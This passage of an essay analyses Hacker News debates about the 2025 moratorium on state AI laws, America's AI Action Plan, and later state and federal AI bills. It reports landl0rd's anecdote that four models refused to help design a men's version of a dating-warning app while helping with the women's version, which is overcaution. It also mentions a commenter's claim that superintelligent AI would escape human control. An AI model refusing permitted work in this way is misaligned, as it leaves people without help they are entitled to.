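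sershe is right about products that people choose for themselves. Someone who dislikes a chatbot can cancel the subscription, and a state that bans the chatbot takes that choice away. The argument is much weaker for hiring and insurance, where the person affected often isn't the customer. An employer buys the hiring software, so a rejected applicant has no subscription to cancel. soraminazuki brought up robots that reject health insurance claims, but sershe blamed the high price of care on a shortage of doctors, and the two were soon arguing about Boeing and gym memberships. Even if sershe is right about prices, a patient still needs some way to challenge a denial.

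munificent's account fits these cases better than sershe's, though voting is, as sershe suggests, a slow and clumsy remedy for a bad algorithm. sershe's account also leaves out the federal government. bgwalter pointed out that the ban applied to state and local governments and left the president free to issue orders about AI.

jwitthuhn defended the ban on free-speech grounds in the Blood in the Machine thread, calling it "purely a good thing". The argument was that Phil Zimmermann had established that software is speech by publishing PGP, his encryption program, so state restrictions on AI must satisfy the First Amendment. Zimmermann's case didn't settle this, because federal investigators dropped it in 1996 without charging him. But in Junger v. Daley (2000), also about encryption, a federal appeals court did hold that the First Amendment protects source code.

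That still doesn't justify the moratorium. If a state AI law violates the First Amendment, a court can already strike it down. The moratorium would have added protection from constitutional laws, including many that have little to do with speech, such as a rule on how an insurer decides claims.

### Who lobbied for the ban

rcpt complained that the Blood in the Machine article blamed all of "Silicon Valley" for the views of a few venture capitalists. Jolter replied that the ban's backers were "not exactly marginal players" and that a company's leaders decide its politics, whatever its engineers think. "Who? Elon?" rcpt asked. Jolter quoted the article, which named Google, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

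Later reporting largely supports Jolter. Obsolete found that all four had asked the White House for federal preemption of state AI laws in their submissions on the Action Plan. It also cited a Financial Times report that a lobbyist working for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft was pushing for the moratorium. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) described powerful Silicon Valley leaders backing the moratorium in late June. Musk was a poor guess, because he had supported a California AI safety bill the year before, and a consultant told Obsolete that people were still trying to get him to comment on the moratorium.

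But the House text went further than Google or OpenAI had asked, because it would have preempted state laws without putting anything in their place. Google wanted a "unified national framework" and OpenAI a voluntary one. A technology lobbyist told Obsolete that the provision was a "fluke" that came from Andreessen Horowitz, and that the larger companies wanted it but feared looking greedy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, publicly opposed it as "far too blunt an instrument". None of this reporting measured what engineers thought, and Jolter had never claimed that all engineers agreed with their employers.

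lantastic suspected that politicians were protecting the industry in return for campaign contributions. In August, after the ban had failed, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz were backing a $100 million network of super PACs, which are political funds that can spend without limit if they stay independent of candidates. It planned to support AI-friendly politicians from both parties. This shows that the industry was willing to spend heavily, but not that anyone had traded the moratorium for money. The companies were also spending against one another by the following summer. An independent researcher quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) said that the political fight mirrored the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic.

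### AI safety

Severe risks from AI hardly came up. In the three May threads, nobody argued that states needed their powers in case AI escaped human control or killed large numbers of people. Commenters worried far more about insurers, employers and the power of large companies.

The clearest request for safety regulation came in June from fasthands9, who wanted "some type of safety inspection of the top labs" to make them spend a minimum amount on safety, but admitted that this sounded heavy-handed. The House text would have stopped a state from enforcing such a rule because it singles out AI. New York's legislature had passed a bill that month requiring developers of powerful models to test them and assess their risks, and Frazier and Thierer had cited the bill as an example of what the moratorium should prevent.

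AuryGlenz argued that the possibility of very powerful AI was a reason to keep states from regulating it. Even a tiny chance of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) made AI "a huge matter of national security", in AuryGlenz's view, and other countries would not accept California's rules. That is a reason to worry about falling behind, but someone who thinks such a system may be near also has more reason to want it inspected. AuryGlenz didn't explain who would inspect it if the states could not.

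An appeal against the ban appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many readers worry about catastrophic risks from AI, in the same week as the first Hacker News threads. Elmore and De Simone (2025), in *[urgent] Americans*, asked readers to call their senators every day until the provision was removed. In their sample script, they warned that AI "could cause mass harm within the next few years" and that states would be unable to protect people for a decade. The replies were more like the Hacker News discussions, with long exchanges about the Commerce Clause and the Byrd Rule. In the Ars Technica thread, juansebastianl also posted a link for contacting members of Congress, with a script about insurance denials.

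## How Hacker News received America's AI Action Plan

### The plan and the three orders

Trump commissioned the Action Plan in his first week back in office and gave officials 180 days to write it. Its authors were Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office; David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, according to *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. More than 10,000 people and organisations had sent in suggestions.

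Good Morning America's *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China* (2025) counted over 90 federal actions in the plan, which has three "pillars". "Accelerate AI Innovation" covers deregulation, research and getting businesses and agencies to use AI. "Build American AI Infrastructure" covers data centres, chip factories and electricity. "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security" covers selling American AI to allies while keeping advanced chips from rivals.

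Under the plan's short passage on state law, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the federal government should keep AI-related money away from states whose "burdensome" AI rules would waste it, but should leave them free to adopt "prudent" ones, provided these don't hold back innovation in an "unduly restrictive" way. The plan doesn't define "burdensome" or "prudent". It recommends that agencies awarding AI-related funding consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make the money less effective.

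The plan binds nobody. As CSET pointed out, its proposals are only proposals. On the same day, though, Trump signed three executive orders, which federal agencies do have to follow:

- *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* aims to speed up approval of data centres and their power supply.
- *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an export programme for packages of chips, models and software.
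- *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* restricts which language models agencies may buy.

None of the orders dealt with state AI laws, so the funding passage remained a recommendation.

### Energy

Much of the early discussion in joelburget's thread was about electricity. softwaredoug wrote that AI and clean energy were at an inflection point and that the United States would probably thrive at AI while leaving clean energy to other countries. Lonestar1440 replied that American energy production was growing faster every year. margalabargala answered that much of the country's remaining oil is expensive to extract, so if the rest of the world switched to solar and batteries, oil prices would fall and American wells would close. Lonestar1440 thought that was possible but pointed out that world demand for oil wasn't falling yet.

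softwaredoug had meant something narrower: who would own the inventions and factories of the clean energy industry. Figures for oil and gas output don't answer that.

Some commenters criticized the plan's list of new energy sources, which names advanced geothermal power, nuclear fission and nuclear fusion, but not solar or wind. "What a joke," wrote mlsu, since nobody has a working commercial fusion plant. mbgerring objected that the plan asked for "dispatchable" sources, which operators can turn up when they need more power, but left out grid batteries. zamadatix replied that fission usually counts as dispatchable and that batteries store power rather than produce it, but agreed that leaving them out was a shame.

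wyager gave the best reason to doubt solar, which is that AI's demand for power doesn't follow the sun. dismalpedigree suggested training models during the day and only answering users' requests at night. But a data centre that shuts down when the sun sets needs about three times the buildings and hardware to do the same work, creato pointed out. That is a good argument against idle chips, though a data centre can also use batteries or draw on the grid at night. Kon5ole had the better case on speed: the country generated 64 terawatt-hours more solar power in 2024 than in 2023, and matching that with nuclear power would have meant building five large reactors in one year.

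Some of the enthusiasm for solar rested on bad arithmetic. The user 542354234235 calculated that panels over Walmart's car parks could meet almost half of American electricity demand. Another user, klaff, noticed a mix-up between watts and kilowatts, and the corrected figure was about half of one per cent.

The omission of solar also bothered people who liked the plan. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and worries a good deal about its dangers, called it "glaring" in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good* and asked why solar didn't count as being at the technological frontier.

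### Red tape

msgodel asked, "What red tape?" and added, "Anyone can buy/rent a GPU(s) and train stuff." (GPUs are the chips that most AI runs on.) nerevarthelame read the deregulation section and found that it cited no specific regulation, only executive orders calling for the removal of any that got in the way. This is nearly right, since the section's first recommendation is to ask businesses and the public which federal rules hinder AI. The closest it comes to a target is the Federal Trade Commission's past investigations and orders.

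fragmede had a better answer than the section itself. AI needs power plants, so the question was whether anyone had tried to build a nuclear or coal plant in the past decade. The infrastructure part of the plan does name laws, among them the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes agencies study a project's effects before approving it. msgodel was right about writing and training a model, and fragmede was right about building the places where it runs. Neither point has much to do with state AI laws, which mostly concern how people use the software.

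Health care was the one field where commenters argued about deregulation in detail. America's AI Action Plan called for a "try-first" culture in American industry and described medicine as slow to adopt AI. Thrymr replied that medicine already had clear standards for managing risk, and that they were incompatible with trying unproven things first. terminalshort defended taking more risk, arguing that a person is far more likely to die of cancer or heart disease than from an experimental drug, so faster research could prevent more deaths than it causes. terminalshort added that failed treatments are usually useless, not harmful. But a useless treatment can do harm if the patient takes it in place of one that works.

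bko wanted to get routine prescriptions from a chatbot and skip the waiting room. slg answered that if a drug is safe to take without a doctor, the government should let pharmacies sell it over the counter, and replacing the doctor with AI would only swap one gatekeeper for another. That seems right for most of bko's cases. giantg2 thought AI could at least cut the cost of billing, but sorcerer-mar described one set of companies using AI to bill insurers and another using it to deny the claims.

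The plan's proposal was more cautious than "try-first" suggests. It recommended that regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration set up "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test AI tools and share the results.

### Would the plan do anything, and for whom?

anonyonoor noted that Hacker News readers always ask what European AI initiatives actually do, and thought it fair to ask the same here. What did the document enact, and had anyone allocated money? AvAn12 had a simple test: "The budget is the policy, stripped of rhetoric." rs186 called most of the recommendations "empty talk".

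AlanYx disagreed, arguing that the parts of the plan reinforced one another. AlanYx said that state rules such as the computing threshold in California's SB 1047 were "going to be targets", and that American involvement in the Council of Europe's AI treaty was at risk. SB 1047, a safety bill for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, was an odd example because California's governor had vetoed it the previous September. But AlanYx recognized that a president can use a document with no legal force to show agencies what he wants from them.

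Other sceptics doubted that the government could carry out the plan. academia_hack wrote that every competent AI specialist they knew in federal service had quit in the past six months. whodidntante complained that a $42.5 billion programme for rural internet access had spent nothing on broadband after four years. The programme was BEAD, the fund to which Cruz had tied the moratorium weeks earlier, but whodidntante mentioned it only as an example of waste.

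anonyonoor was right about the plan but had overlooked the orders. Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025) described the plan as largely about "messaging" a hands-off approach, which is close to rs186's view. The orders gave agencies actual instructions on permits, exports and purchasing.

thephyber thought the document "reads like a trade group lobbying the government". tiahura answered that national security had made something like it inevitable. If security were the concern, thephyber replied, the administration would not have let Nvidia sell powerful chips to China.

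Some evidence supports thephyber. CSET found that the funding passage matched what several large companies had asked for when they complained about a patchwork of state laws. Industry got much of what it wanted on regulation, but less elsewhere. Google and others had stressed that immigration was important for recruiting AI researchers, but the plan doesn't mention it. The plan also calls for tighter enforcement of limits on chip exports, including ways to check where chips end up, which doesn't favor chip makers.

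### Open-weight models

Support for open-weight models was the most popular part of the plan in the thread. LorenDB was pleased that the plan distinguished open weights from open source. AlanYx called the support for open models "the most important thing here", saying that the European Union's AI Act puts a heavy burden on decentralised projects and that some prominent researchers wanted to ban open models.

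rs186 replied that encouragement without money was worth no more than a commenter's. bigyabai could not find "a single actionable thing" in the section. That goes too far, since the plan proposes giving researchers more access to computing power through an existing federal pilot programme. It doesn't put a figure on any of this, however.

jonplackett asked how giving models away would help America dominate, if anyone could use them. sunaookami said that was the point: people abroad would use American models instead of Chinese ones. somenameforme expected this to fail because every major country would see the dependency coming and favour its own systems. Mowshowitz raised a different difficulty. The plan wants open models "founded on American values", but once a developer releases a model, anyone can change its values.

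jsnider3 objected most sharply, saying he thought AI models would soon be major security risks and that nobody can recall an open model after releasing it. rwmj doubted that closed models were much safer, because any large company or government could build or steal one, and some companies don't care how people use theirs. patcon answered that a company hosting a private model can watch how people use it and change the safeguards, but nobody can monitor an open model running on someone else's hardware.

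patcon has the better of this exchange. rwmj's point about governments is fair, but most people who might misuse a model can't train or steal one. The plan avoids the problem by leaving the decision to release a model with its developer.

### "Woke AI" and free speech

The longest political argument was about bias. The plan calls for AI that protects free speech, but recommends that the government buy language models only from companies whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Karawebnetwork quoted the order that put this recommendation into effect, which lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as objectionable ideas. The commenter asked how the government could protect speech while suppressing such topics. timoth3y expected companies that wanted to keep their contracts to adopt the administration's version of the truth.

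landl0rd made the strongest defence. Most leading models lean left and libertarian, landl0rd argued, probably because the American media they learn from do. As a test, landl0rd had asked four models to sketch an app like Tea, where women post warnings about men they have dated, and then a version for men. All four helped with the women's app and refused the men's. nickpsecurity blamed the companies' own training for pushing one philosophy, and wanted models that were neutral or that users could adjust.

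landl0rd posted no transcripts, and one request can't establish how a model behaves in general. Still, if the result holds, it is a real double standard. jakelazaroff replied that attempts to remove a supposed left-wing bias had gone badly, since Elon Musk's Grok had recently started praising Hitler. landl0rd called this a false choice, reasonably enough: one company's failure doesn't show that balance is impossible.

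Evidence that models lean left doesn't show who should correct them. One commenter, sbelskie, asked, "So the government should step in to dictate what neutrality means?" An order that calls only one side's ideas dogma is a poor guide to neutrality.

The order is milder than most of its critics in the thread assumed. It covers only what the federal government buys, and Mowshowitz pointed out that a company can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions. He didn't expect the order to change what agencies buy. Private users can still ask any model about systemic racism, which weakens the contradiction Karawebnetwork pointed out but doesn't remove it, because a company that sells the same model to everyone may adjust it for all of them to please one large buyer. mortarion predicted separate American and international versions.

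troyvit had quoted another instruction, to remove references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change from a federal guide to managing AI risks. According to CSET, the guide doesn't specifically mention misinformation.

### State law and safety

Only one of the 670 comments, AlanYx's remark about SB 1047, was about state AI laws. Commenters often used the word "state", but in phrases such as "nation state" or in asides about where to register a company. Nobody seems to have used "preempt" or "moratorium", although the Senate vote had taken place three weeks earlier.

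Commenters paid little more attention to safety. daniel_iversen noticed that the word "safety" was missing from the front page of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* website, and nobody replied. nickpsecurity used it to describe training that they thought covertly introduced politics. In the thread's most alarmed comment, which didn't use the word, paradox242 argued that a superintelligent system would soon escape its makers' control and called for "a global commitment to banning the development of AGI". That comment got no replies either, though it was posted late.

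Two specialists who take such risks seriously viewed the plan much more favorably. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, written for the Institute for Law and AI, praised the plan's proposals to prepare for AI emergencies and to test advanced models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Mowshowitz was surprised that the plan supported research into how models work and how to control them. The plan never mentions artificial general intelligence, and he thought many of its proposals were too weak, but he called it "insufficient but helpful".

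The commenters and the specialists reached different verdicts partly because they were judging different things. Mowshowitz set the rhetoric aside and went through the proposals one at a time. Many commenters were judging the administration, and Mobius01 said that its recent actions contradicted several of the plan's stated goals. It is reasonable to weigh the administration's conduct when the plan depends on officials to carry it out, but by focusing on that, commenters passed over most of what the specialists liked.

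Bullock welcomed the plan's passage on state law as a retreat from the moratorium but doubted it would have much effect, because it was hard to find any significant AI-related federal funding that states received. The plan also calls for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with its work. Bullock thought a telecommunications law was unlikely to let the FCC override state AI laws broadly.

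Mowshowitz was more worried, because he thought the plan could have the same effect as the moratorium if "unduly restrictive" meant any restriction at all. He quoted Trump's speech at the launch, in which the president asked for a single federal standard and told the industry "you can't have one state holding you up".

### Preemption after the plan

Trump's speech was a better guide to later policy than the plan's wording. In December 2025, after Congress had again declined to pass a moratorium, he signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some of their BEAD money. The order also directed the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard that would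 override state rules. Bullock had doubted that the law would support this kind of step.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, and the states kept legislating. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of advanced AI to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It also protects whistleblowers. The law uses the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations that AlanYx had expected the federal government to target.

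New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reported that it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require yearly independent audits, which no other state had imposed on these companies, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

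The debate in Congress had moved far from the House text of May 2025. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) described three major proposals before Congress in early December 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a federal AI regulator inside the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None had become law, and none would override a stronger state law.
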